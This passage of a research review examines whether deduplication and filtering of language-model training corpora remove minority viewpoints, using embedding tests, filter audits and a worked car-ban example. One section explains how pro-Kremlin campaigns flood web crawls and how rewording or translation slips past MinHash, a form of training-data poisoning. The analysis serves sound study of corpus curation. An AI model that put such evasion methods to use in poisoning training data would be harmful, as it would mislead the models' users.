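Opposing essays differ in far more than one word. When Sparacino and colleagues compared ordinary arguments for and against the same claims, the two sides shared only about 9% of their words, whereas the original and its negation in the polar-bear example are nearly identical. This difference is the best reason to think sentence tests overstate the danger. An essay about shopkeepers' lost income and an essay about children's lungs may score well below 0.93 even if both are about the same car ban.

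The ArguAna result weakens this reassurance, because plain cosine similarity tends to rank a counterargument near the argument it answers. But a high rank doesn't always mean a high similarity. The nearest text in a collection could have a similarity of 0.95 or 0.75, and at the usual cutoffs it would be at risk of removal only at 0.95.

Text length can also affect similarity scores. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 comments from two political forums on Reddit and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With one BGE embedding model, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150, while with another model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. A cutoff checked on sentences may therefore be looser for documents, depending on the model. But these averages are far below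 a cutoff of 0.93, so two random political comments are very unlikely to count as duplicates, and the risk is confined to texts that already resemble each other.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports that the embeddings of long texts become harder to tell apart mainly when each text mixes several meanings, and less so when it repeats one. An essay that presents its opponents' case before answering it mixes meanings in this way.

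Averaging the embeddings of 512-token chunks, as in *ManufactuBERT*, can also make articles with opposing conclusions look alike. Suppose two newspapers print the same three-chunk agency report on the car ban, and each adds a chunk of comment, one for the ban and one against. If the report's three chunks have the same embedding, and the comments have a similarity of 0.8 to each of those chunks and 0.6 to each other, the averaged documents have a similarity of 0.97. MinHash would probably keep both articles, because they share three of five distinct chunks, an overlap of about 0.6, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.7. The semantic step would delete one of the articles, including its comment.

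The closest thing to a large test on documents is *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to find the passage in a document that supports a particular claim and rewrite it to support the opposite, leaving the rest unchanged. In one case, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. They then compared the scores that search systems gave the two versions for the same query.

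Two embedding models, Qwen3 and Jina, scored the original document higher than a version with one claim reversed in 56% and 52% of pairs, barely better than chance. The scores within a pair typically differed by about 0.01. BM25, an older method that matches words, scored the original higher in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those where less than 2% of the text had changed. Scoring the original higher isn't necessarily correct, because a query about a topic doesn't always favour one side. The small gaps are more informative, because they suggest that reversing one claim hardly changes how close a document's embedding is to the query's.

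This finding applies most directly to documents that are nearly identical apart from one claim, such as a campaign letter and its hostile rewrite. MinHash would already merge many of these. The finding doesn't show what happens when two people who disagree write separately. The pairs also concern factual claims, and when two people checked a sample, one judged the reversal to be a contradiction in 90% of cases and the other in 78%.

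### Dialects and translations

Minority groups may also express a common opinion in language that the embedding model handles differently. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested this with EmbeddingGemma, the default model in NVIDIA's software. Tweets in African American Vernacular English had an average similarity of 0.92 to their human rewrites in Standard American English, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. When software converted standard sentences into five dialects by rule, their similarity to the originals was above 0.98.

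An average similarity of 0.92 is just under the quick-start cutoff of 0.93, so some such pairs would probably merge. One version would remain, so the corpus would keep the opinion but could lose a community's way of expressing it. The tweets and their rewrites have the same meaning by design, so they can't show whether the model would also merge a dialect text with a standard one that disagrees with it.

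Translations were much farther apart. Yang translated the standard versions of the tweets into six languages, from French to Yoruba, and found average similarities of 0.53 to 0.87. At most published cutoffs, a program using this model would usually keep both versions. Cao's negations scored 0.93 to 0.97 in other models, which suggests that embeddings can rate an English sentence as more similar to its English contradiction than to a faithful translation. Confirming this would require running both comparisons in the same model.

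### What a better test would need to show

None of these experiments measures how often independently written documents with opposing views count as duplicates. A suitable test would pair full-length articles on the same questions and sort the pairs into those that argue the same position for the same reasons, the same position for different reasons, and opposite positions. The second group is essential because a viewpoint includes its reasons.

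The researchers would then embed the articles as a real pipeline does, including any truncation or averaging, and report the share of pairs in each group that pass similarity cutoffs such as 0.93, 0.95 and 0.99. They would need to compare pairs of similar length and word overlap to avoid repeating the confusion that Frias identified. If opposing pairs passed as often as agreeing ones, the embedding would not protect dissent, but if almost no opposing pairs passed, the concern about stance would apply mainly to rewritten copies and shared passages.

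Part of this work needs no new data, because Abrishamchian and colleagues recorded the cosine similarity between each edited document and its source. Anyone can use those scores to count how many reversed documents would pass a given cutoff with the embedding model used in that study. Testing independently written essays would still require a separate collection, large enough to detect even a low rate of opposing pairs passing the cutoff. If 1% passed, a lone dissenting article in a cluster with 1,000 mainstream ones would have about ten matches, any of which could cause its deletion.

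## When copies are deleted, do rare views gain or lose ground?

Deduplication can raise or lower a rare view's share of a corpus. The share rises when the view's documents are kept at a higher rate than average. Rare views therefore tend to gain when the majority repeats itself. They lose when their own supporters rely on repetition, or when the program treats their texts as copies of more common texts.

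### The survival-rate rule

Suppose a corpus has N documents and view i accounts for a share p_i of them. If a fraction s_i of the view's documents survives, N × p_i × s_i of them remain. Adding up this product for every view gives the size of the new corpus. Dividing the first number by the second cancels N and leaves the view's new share:

new share of view i = p_i s_i / (p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + p_3 s_3 + …)

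A view's share of the corpus grows exactly when its survival rate, the fraction of its documents that remain after deduplication, is higher than that of the corpus as a whole. Dividing the view's survival rate by the corpus's gives the factor by which its share changes. If 80% of a view's documents remain but only 40% of the corpus does, the view's share doubles.

If a program correctly keeps one copy of every text, a view whose texts average three copies each has a survival rate of one third. A view then gains ground when its texts have fewer copies than the corpus average.

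The rule applies to each step separately, and the steps can have opposite effects. In CuraWeb, the Meituan corpus, MinHash kept 34% of the documents and the semantic pass kept 81% of those, leaving 28% of the original pool. A viewpoint with no near-copies would have almost tripled its share in the first step. If the semantic pass had then deleted 70% of that viewpoint's documents, the viewpoint's share would still have been slightly larger than in the original pool. An auditor who compared only the raw crawl with the finished corpus would record a gain and miss the loss in the semantic pass.

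### Four views on one question

In this hypothetical example, 1,000 documents discuss the old-town car ban. View A, in 900 documents, supports the ban for cleaner air. View B, in 80, opposes it because shops would lose customers. View C, in 15, opposes it because disabled residents depend on driving. View D, in 5, is that only tourist coaches should be banned. The table shows how many documents remain in three cases and each view's share of them.

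| View | Before | Case 1: copies within views | Case 2: rare views absorbed | Case 3: D was one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 (90%) | 300 (78.9%) | 300 (82.2%) | 300 (79.8%) |
| B | 80 (8%) | 60 (15.8%) | 60 (16.4%) | 60 (16.0%) |
| C | 15 (1.5%) | 15 (3.9%) | 5 (1.4%) | 15 (4.0%) |
| D | 5 (0.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 0 | 1 (0.27%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 365 | 376 |

In case 1, the program deletes only true copies, and most of those are reposts of A. D loses nothing while the corpus shrinks to 38% of its original size, so D's share rises from 0.5% to 1.3%.

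In case 2, the program also marks ten of C's documents and all of D's as duplicates of texts that express other views, so D disappears. C keeps a third of its documents, the same fraction as A, and its share falls slightly because 36.5% of all documents are kept. B's share doubles, so someone counting supporters and opponents would think that dissent had gained ground.

In case 3, D's five documents are the same text posted on five sites. The program correctly identifies them as copies, but D's share still falls by almost half.

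Cases 2 and 3 both reduce D's share, but they do different damage. The corpus in case 3 still contains everything anyone wrote in favour of D, while in case 2 the argument is gone. An audit therefore needs the number of distinct texts as well as the share. (Ecologists' diversity measures, called Hill numbers, can condense each column into one figure, but some of them barely register a loss as small as D's.)

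A view's share can also change while its number of documents stays the same. In case 1, D has five documents before and after deduplication. A developer who wants to train on 1,000 documents and has only 380 has to repeat them or find others. If the developer repeats them, the model would process each about 2.6 times, and so process D's documents 13 times in total instead of 5. Whether a model's grasp of a view depends more on its share or on its number of documents is an empirical question.

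### Whose text has the most copies?

News is among the most heavily copied kinds of text. Lee and colleagues found that 13.6% of the documents in RealNews were near-duplicates, against 3.0% in C4 and 0.4% in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Many of the news copies were the same article on several sites, whereas those in C4 were largely computer-generated pages. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, while RealNews had been through only a cruder check on the first 100 characters of each article. Still, news agencies and large publishers are the most likely to have their articles reprinted, so deleting copies should usually reduce the share of views that already have wide distribution, as in case 1.

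Case 3 can apply to small communities. For *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected web pages in four minority languages of China: Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh in Arabic script and Mongolian in its traditional script. They found that websites in these languages often repost from one another. Deduplication and filtering left about 85% of the crawled Tibetan text, 72% of the Kazakh, 57% of the Mongolian and 47% of the Uyghur. They don't report the two steps separately or compare these languages with Chinese or English, so the figures can't show that minority-language sites copy more than others. If these sites do copy more, deduplication would shrink their languages' share of a multilingual corpus.

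This evidence is about languages rather than views, and most of the MC² corpus is news. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) report in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb2. When deduplication removes copies of Uyghur pages, some of those copies therefore come from state media.

For religious and activist texts, the case rests on reasoning rather than measurement. People circulate prayers, sermons, petitions and open letters so that others will repeat them word for word. A movement that relies on one agreed text would therefore lose more copies than one whose members each write their own. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) name interest groups and religious denominations among the institutions that could shape training data by making text plentiful. However, they measured only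 governments and, in a small side study, public health advice.

### Copies from one crawl to the next

Much of the repetition in web corpora comes from Common Crawl visiting the same pages repeatedly. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) ran MinHash across 96 crawls, from newest to oldest, and deleted any page that matched one they had already kept. The oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text. A model trained on the remaining text did little better than one trained on text with no deduplication.

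To find out why, they trained two models on text from a single 2013 crawl. The first used the roughly 31 billion tokens that had survived. The second used text that the procedure had deleted, after they removed the copies within it. The second model scored higher. When they inspected the surviving text, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages than in the deleted text.

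Most of the good pages from 2013 were still in the corpus, because a page is deleted only if it matches one from a later crawl, but they made up a smaller share of it. A page that stays online for years accumulates copies, while a spam page may appear only once, so deleting copies raises the spam's share. Penedo and colleagues then tried deduplicating each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models. They tested the models on knowledge and reasoning rather than viewpoints, but the same mechanism would affect opinions. Removing copies across crawls raises the share of everything that appeared only once, including both a lone dissenter's blog and keyword spam.

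State media show how hard it is to predict who gains. Li and colleagues found 79 million state-media pages in the English FineWeb, but only 21 million when they kept just the latest version of each web address. In a sample of 3,000 repeated articles, 59% were identical and the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout. In other languages, the same procedure cut the total only from 39 million to 37 million, probably because FineWeb2's developers had already removed most repeats within each language.

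State media might gain share if a developer deduplicated across crawls. Matching addresses left 27% of the English state-media pages, whereas deduplicating across all crawls left Penedo and colleagues with only 20% as much text as deduplicating each crawl separately. But the two percentages come from different methods, and matching addresses misses copies on other sites that MinHash would delete, so state media could instead lose share.

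### Organised repetition

The best argument for deduplication is that it stops people from gaining influence by publishing copies. Suppose a campaign for view D posts one article on 500 sites. Without deduplication, D's share of the old-town corpus jumps from 0.5% to 34%, so the groups that can afford the most websites gain the largest shares. If the program deletes copies as in case 1, it keeps only one of the 500 posts, and D ends with 1.6%.

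Deduplication already works well against commercial spam. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a web corpus, reports that MinHash excels at finding templated documents, including placeholder text that sites repeat to attract search engines.

Political campaigns now publish on a similar scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published more than 3.7 million articles repurposed from Russian outlets and Telegram channels, according to *The Pravda network* by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes portals that appear to be fully automated, carry no original content and translate what they repost. Maldita.es' *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025) covers 25 Telegram channels often cited by the network's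 Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque sites. Nearly a third of the channels' posts reappeared on Pravda sites, usually within ten minutes.

These pages are reaching Common Crawl, the archive from which developers build corpora. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl, but what matters is their share of the documents on a single question, and a few hundred articles could be the majority on an obscure one.

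DFRLab also gave Meta's large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. This fits the idea that copies of one text matter more than the number of pages, but one article and one site are too few to establish it. Meta also deduplicates its data, so outsiders can't tell how many copies of the RT article the model was trained on.

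Document-level deduplication can miss text that is repeated across pages that otherwise differ. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it did not reduce the survival of mass-posted comments.

### Rewording and translation

MinHash is effective only against a campaign that repeats its wording. FineWeb's version compares five-word sequences and divides each document's signature into 14 groups of 8 entries. Two documents match if all 8 entries agree in at least one group. If their overlap is J, a given group agrees with probability J⁸, so the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴. This is 77% for an overlap of 0.75 and 5% for 0.5. For full restatements like Frias's, which overlap by about 0.06, the chance is practically zero.

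Suppose the campaign for D has a language model write 500 different versions of its article. MinHash keeps all 500 because their wording differs, but it removes 600 of A's documents and 20 of B's because ordinary people and newspapers repost text unchanged. Deduplicating by wording therefore strengthens the campaign, raising D's share from 34% to 57%.

Semantic deduplication could correct this. If it caught nine in ten of the reworded articles and deleted nothing else, D would end with 13%. It is unclear whether it would catch that many, because direct tests on propaganda are lacking. In the polar-bear example, most embedding models failed to merge the sentence with its paraphrase at a cutoff of 0.93, though versions of a whole article might be closer together than those two sentences. But a developer who loosens the threshold to catch rewordings also merges more texts that disagree, so protecting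 against a campaign harms the isolated dissenters in case 2.

Translations are even harder to catch. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, reports that the first articles in Pravda's Catalan, Basque and Galician sections appeared at the same time and were virtually identical translations. Such translations share almost no word sequences, and in Yang's tests translations were usually too far apart to count as semantic duplicates. A campaign can therefore keep at least one copy of its text in each language, and a copy has the most weight in languages with few other pages.

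### Has mass publishing changed chatbots' answers?

Estimates vary widely depending on the questions researchers ask. An early audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten chatbots repeated Pravda's false narratives in about a third of answers. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), citing this study, reports that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

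The largest of these audits, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), supports the lower estimates. An automated system put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself. Results were worse in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a Global Disinformation Index brief on topics chosen because reliable sources had hardly covered them. It reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers, though it used only 128 answers per model.

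Much of this has little to do with pretraining, because chatbots also search the web while answering. During Latvia's 2026 election, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, found sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. They attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages, which deduplicating a training corpus wouldn't change.

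The best evidence for an effect through training comes from China. Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. The articles probably had more influence than they would in an ordinary corpus, because the model was trained on them last and had seen little Chinese before.

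Some developers remove propaganda by its source instead of by repetition. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports excluding domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This removes every page on those domains, however it is worded, and makes the decision about a viewpoint's source explicit, but it misses copies on other sites. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, that shared long passages with state-coordinated articles. Only 12% of them came from a known government or news domain.

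## What have experiments and audits found about who is lost?

No published study appears to have trained language models with and without semantic deduplication and compared the viewpoints they express. In the closest experiment, which used captioned images, semantic deduplication slightly reduced the share of images showing groups outside the majority. The model trained on the deduplicated images had larger accuracy gaps between men and women, although some other gaps narrowed. Audits of text have mostly tested filters, which work differently from deduplication, and these audits count mentions of groups, not opinions.

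### An experiment on images and captions

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained three CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with text, on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from Common Crawl. About 375 million of its image-caption pairs were still available. They trained the first model on all of these pairs, the second on the half that SemDeDup kept, and the third on a half chosen by FairDeDup, their own variant of SemDeDup, which favours under-represented groups when choosing which of several similar images to keep.

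The deduplication programs compared only images, so if two websites had published the same photograph of a demonstration with opposing captions, SemDeDup could have deleted one caption along with its image.

Average accuracy hardly changed. The model trained on all the data had the right label among its five best guesses for 89.9% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 89.7% for both models trained on half the data. On the six standard tests that Slyman and colleagues highlight, neither of those two models scored more than 0.8 percentage points below the model trained on everything. A developer who ran only these tests would conclude that deleting half the data had almost no effect on performance.

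### Accuracy gaps between groups

The team then tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs that reviewers had labelled with what people were doing and their apparent gender, skin tone and age. For each of 52 classes of people, such as nurses, the team compared how often a model recognised members of two groups. For example, a model that recognised 80% of feminine-looking nurses and 70% of masculine-looking ones would have a gap of 10 percentage points. The table gives the average gap across the classes, with the largest gap in brackets.

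| Groups compared | Whole collection | SemDeDup half | FairDeDup half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 (30.3) | 11.3 (34.6) | 10.9 (29.8) |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 (35.4) | 11.2 (34.2) | 10.5 (32.0) |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 (26.8) | 5.9 (23.0) | 7.5 (22.5) |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 (25.2) | 9.6 (24.8) | 8.7 (15.3) |

With SemDeDup, both gender gaps grew and all four age gaps shrank. For skin tone, the average gap grew but the largest one shrank.

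An image-search test also gave mixed results. The team searched a set of labelled faces with 240 descriptions, such as "a photo of a smart person", and checked who appeared in the first 1,000 results. The less favoured gender typically received about 15% fewer places than its share of the faces would predict with the model trained on the whole collection, and about 20% fewer with the SemDeDup model. The shortfall for the least favoured age group grew from about 46% to 50%, and for the least favoured racial group from 42% to 44%. But the most favoured racial and age groups also became less over-represented.

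These comparisons with the whole collection don't separate the effect of what SemDeDup deleted from the effect of training less. Every model made 16 passes through its data, so those with half as many images also had about half as much training. Slyman and colleagues didn't train a model on a random half of the collection, which would have separated the two effects.

Comparing SemDeDup with FairDeDup avoids this problem, because both models learned from the same amount of data. Seven of the eight gaps in the table are smaller with FairDeDup. This suggests that the choice of which similar item to keep can affect how well a model serves different groups, even when its average accuracy stays the same. Abbas and colleagues found that this choice made almost no difference, but they measured only average accuracy on ImageNet. The evidence is limited, because the comparison includes only one model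 per version of the data, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Which images survived

In a smaller study, Slyman and colleagues deduplicated the FACET photographs directly, so they could see whose images the programs removed. They repeated this ten times with different random starting points for the clustering. With SemDeDup, people outside the majority gender category fell from 32.9% of the collection to 31.9%, people outside the lighter-skinned category from 51.3% to 50.5%, and people who weren't middle-aged from 44.7% to 43.6%. FairDeDup recovered between a third and three quarters of each loss.

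Based on these shares, an image from outside the majority gender category was about 4.5% less likely to survive SemDeDup than one from inside it. The figures were about 3% for skin tone and 4% for age.

The losses are small, but they were measured in large groups. In the skin-tone comparison, the "minority" made up just over half the collection. The study therefore can't show what happens to a group that appears in one image out of 200, which is the more relevant case for a rare viewpoint.

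Opinions also differ from apparent gender and skin tone, the attributes in this experiment, because reviewers can label those by looking at a photograph. Nobody labelled what the captions argued.

### Filters and named people

In text, researchers have mainly audited quality filters and filters for harmful language. Losses from these filters come on top of any from deduplication.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and then tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names in the text and linked them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. They sorted the roughly 128,000 mentions in each sample into four groups. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African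 Americans. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of mostly sexual words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
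| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Under each of the five filters for harmful language, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically increase the under-representation of women.

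Filtering with the Shutterstock list, the strictest of the five, would lower women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality classifiers have a larger effect in the opposite direction. The one trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, would raise women's share to 24.7%. A pipeline that used both kinds of filter could therefore give women a higher share of mentions than they have in the raw crawl.

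Part of the women's loss comes from pornographic pages. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples. Removing a pornographic page and removing a politician's speech can both count as a lost mention of a woman, so the totals don't distinguish between them.

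The audit covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. It counts mentions, so it doesn't show what the pages argued.

### Flag rates for transgender people

A second audit covers groups that the first missed. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 102,727 documents from the same crawl and searched them for sentences mentioning a gender identity or a region of origin. They applied four filters: the two word lists, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on abusive Reddit posts. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content.

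The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones. The three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often: 38.1% against 21.5% for Llama Guard, 48.1% against 33.0% for MD-Judge, and 68.3% against 43.6% for Qwen3Guard. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often, at 3.5% against 5.7%, because its list of slurs lacks terms aimed at transgender people.

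According to the paper's method description, these percentages compare groups only within the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are not removal rates. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit, the same Shutterstock list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions.

Comparing only sentences that at least one filter flagged can also distort the difference between groups. Suppose a word list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags another 20 about the first group but only another 5 about the second. The word list then accounts for 20 of the 40 flagged sentences about the first group (50%) and 20 of the 25 about the second (80%), although it flagged both groups at the same rate.

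The published figures don't quite fit the description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so it's unclear which sentences the percentages cover.

The first audit also found that the Shutterstock list removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, which provides some independent support for the result on women. It didn't examine transgender people separately. A list of sexual words could plausibly remove more text about transgender people, but the size of the difference will be uncertain until someone calculates removal rates over all mentions.

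### The Central American figures

The most extreme result was for sentences mentioning Central America or its people. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Llama Guard flagged 26.2% of sentences for all other regions combined. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that filters and guardrails erase marginalised identities.

They don't report how many sentences the Central American figures are based on. The rounded percentages imply at least about 445, because no smaller number could give both Hatebase's 0.2% and HateBERT's 0.4%. The seventeen regions had 9,975 sentences in total.

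A few hundred sentences could come from very few sources. The paper doesn't mention deduplicating the sample or checking it for repeated text. If one adult website had repeated a block of text naming a Central American nationality on hundreds of pages, a list of sexual words would flag nearly every copy. Hatebase would flag almost none if the block contained no slurs.

A guardrail should give identical sentences the same verdict, so MD-Judge's rate of 65.9% means that a single repeated sentence could make up at most about two thirds of the sample. A repeated passage of several sentences, or a template in which the names change, could still account for nearly all of it. Counting the distinct sentences and websites would show whether repetition explains the figures. Without that count, they are weak evidence that filters treat ordinary writing about Central America differently.

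### What human readers would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to weigh the harm of keeping each of 500 sentences against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged.

The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences. Because both kept most of them, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, usually considered moderate. The researchers had also chosen many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Such sentences are more likely to be borderline, so the students would probably have kept a smaller share of a random sample of flagged text.

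The study's closest evidence on viewpoints comes from 54 sentences that the students marked as worth keeping because they expressed a political view. One accused the Democratic Party of admitting foreigners to gain voters. None of the four pretraining filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. A developer who used a guardrail model to clean a corpus might therefore remove political opinions that the older pretraining filters would keep. One sentence can't show how often this would happen, and the researchers didn't compare removal rates for different political positions.

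### Earlier audits of filters

The 2026 audits build on research into C4. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that C4's filtering was associated with fewer terms for vulnerable groups. C4's developers used the Shutterstock word list, and such lists also removed harmless text by queer people and sex educators.

Later researchers examined other filters and paid more attention to who had written the text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Gururangan and colleagues (2022) as finding that developers' values can enter a corpus through their definition of quality. Lucy and colleagues (2024) used people's self-descriptions on their own websites to study what filters remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that this study found cultural biases in language filters, which can exclude people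 who write non-standard English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluated 16 filters, including some that use large language models to judge quality, in a study of African American Language.

Studying authors and dialects tells us more about the views of minority groups than counting names does. A filter that removes most pages in a dialect also removes the opinions on those pages. But an author's identity doesn't reveal their position on an issue such as a car ban, so these studies can't show whether the lost pages contained viewpoints that the remaining pages lack.

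### Gender bias in models trained on deduplicated text

An audit of a corpus can't show how changing the corpus affects a model trained on it. The closest experiment on text uses Pythia, a family of open models that its developers trained in two versions, one on the Pile corpus and one on a deduplicated copy. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) compared the two versions at seven model sizes.

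Belem and colleagues compared models trained on the original data with models trained on a deduplicated version. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model passes if it gives neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. They found no consistent trend. Across seven model sizes and five sets of sentences, the models trained on deduplicated data passed more often in 14 comparisons and less often in 21. On one set of short sentences, their pass rate was 6.7 percentage points higher at the smallest size, 17.1 points lower at 410 million parameters and 11.7 points lower at the largest size.

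The experiment concerns pronouns, and the paper doesn't describe the deduplication as semantic. The two versions also differ in how much data was repeated. Graphs in *Pythia* (2023) show that the deduplicated models began a second pass through their corpus before training ended. Deleting copies and then repeating the corpus could have opposing effects on bias.

Chance can also produce differences this large. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as a model's starting values. Between seeds, the overall score on a test of stereotypes varied by 3.9 percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. A researcher who trained one model with deduplication and one without could easily mistake such variation for an effect of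 deduplication, especially in a narrow category. Rare viewpoints are narrow categories too, so a convincing experiment would need several models for each version of the corpus.

Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models trained on different data mixtures. Keeping only the documents that a quality classifier ranked in the top 10% raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. They didn't test deduplication, but if its effects also depend on the corpus, it would be risky to generalise from one experiment.

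### The closest evidence on opinions

Few studies measure positions on political questions in training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of four corpora: the Pile, RefinedWeb and two used for Olmo 3. They used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and identify whether it supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as restricting migration or expanding the welfare state.

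The four corpora leaned in the same direction on all eight policies, and their scores across the policies had an average correlation of 0.96. Some corpora leaned more strongly than others on certain policies, notably foreign and economic policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's broad political orientation. The corpora's positions also correlated with those of the models trained on them, at an average of 0.88. That figure includes models and datasets from later stages of training.

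This is mildly reassuring about the balance between left and right, but it is little evidence about the effects of deduplication. The developers of RefinedWeb and Olmo 3 had already deduplicated their corpora, and the researchers used the deduplicated version of the Pile, so the study has no corpus without deduplication for comparison. The corpora also differ in sources and filters.

A score that compares support with opposition can also change little when a whole viewpoint is lost. Ceron and colleagues subtract the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divide by the total of both. In the old-town example, 900 documents support the car ban and 95 oppose it, 15 of them because disabled residents depend on driving. The score is 805/995, or 0.81. If a program deleted all 15, the score would rise only to 820/980, or 0.84.

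Labelling is another obstacle. Agreement between the two people who annotated 200 documents for the study averaged a kappa of 0.66, ranging from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Identifying the reasons a document gives would probably be harder than identifying which side it takes.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have run the direct experiment, partly because of its cost. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering and deduplication as interventions on a model's training data, whose effects researchers could in principle measure by changing one step and retraining. It adds that retraining for every candidate data mixture is often infeasible.

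But several teams have already produced most of what such an experiment needs. The DataComp-LM and CuraWeb teams trained models with and without semantic deduplication and scored them on general tasks. *Spokes* (2026) describes training one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each to compare semantic deduplication with random sampling and quality filtering on two corpora. Researchers with access to such models could test them on disputed questions, and those with the corpora could label the deleted documents.

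The deleted documents would be easier to interpret than models' survey answers. Models that have only been pretrained often fail to answer survey questions properly. Ceron and colleagues received so many invalid answers from Pythia that the correlation between its answers and its corpus wasn't statistically significant. A count of deleted documents doesn't depend on a model's answers and could show directly whether the program had removed the last text making a particular argument.

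## Does a view deleted from the corpus disappear from the model?

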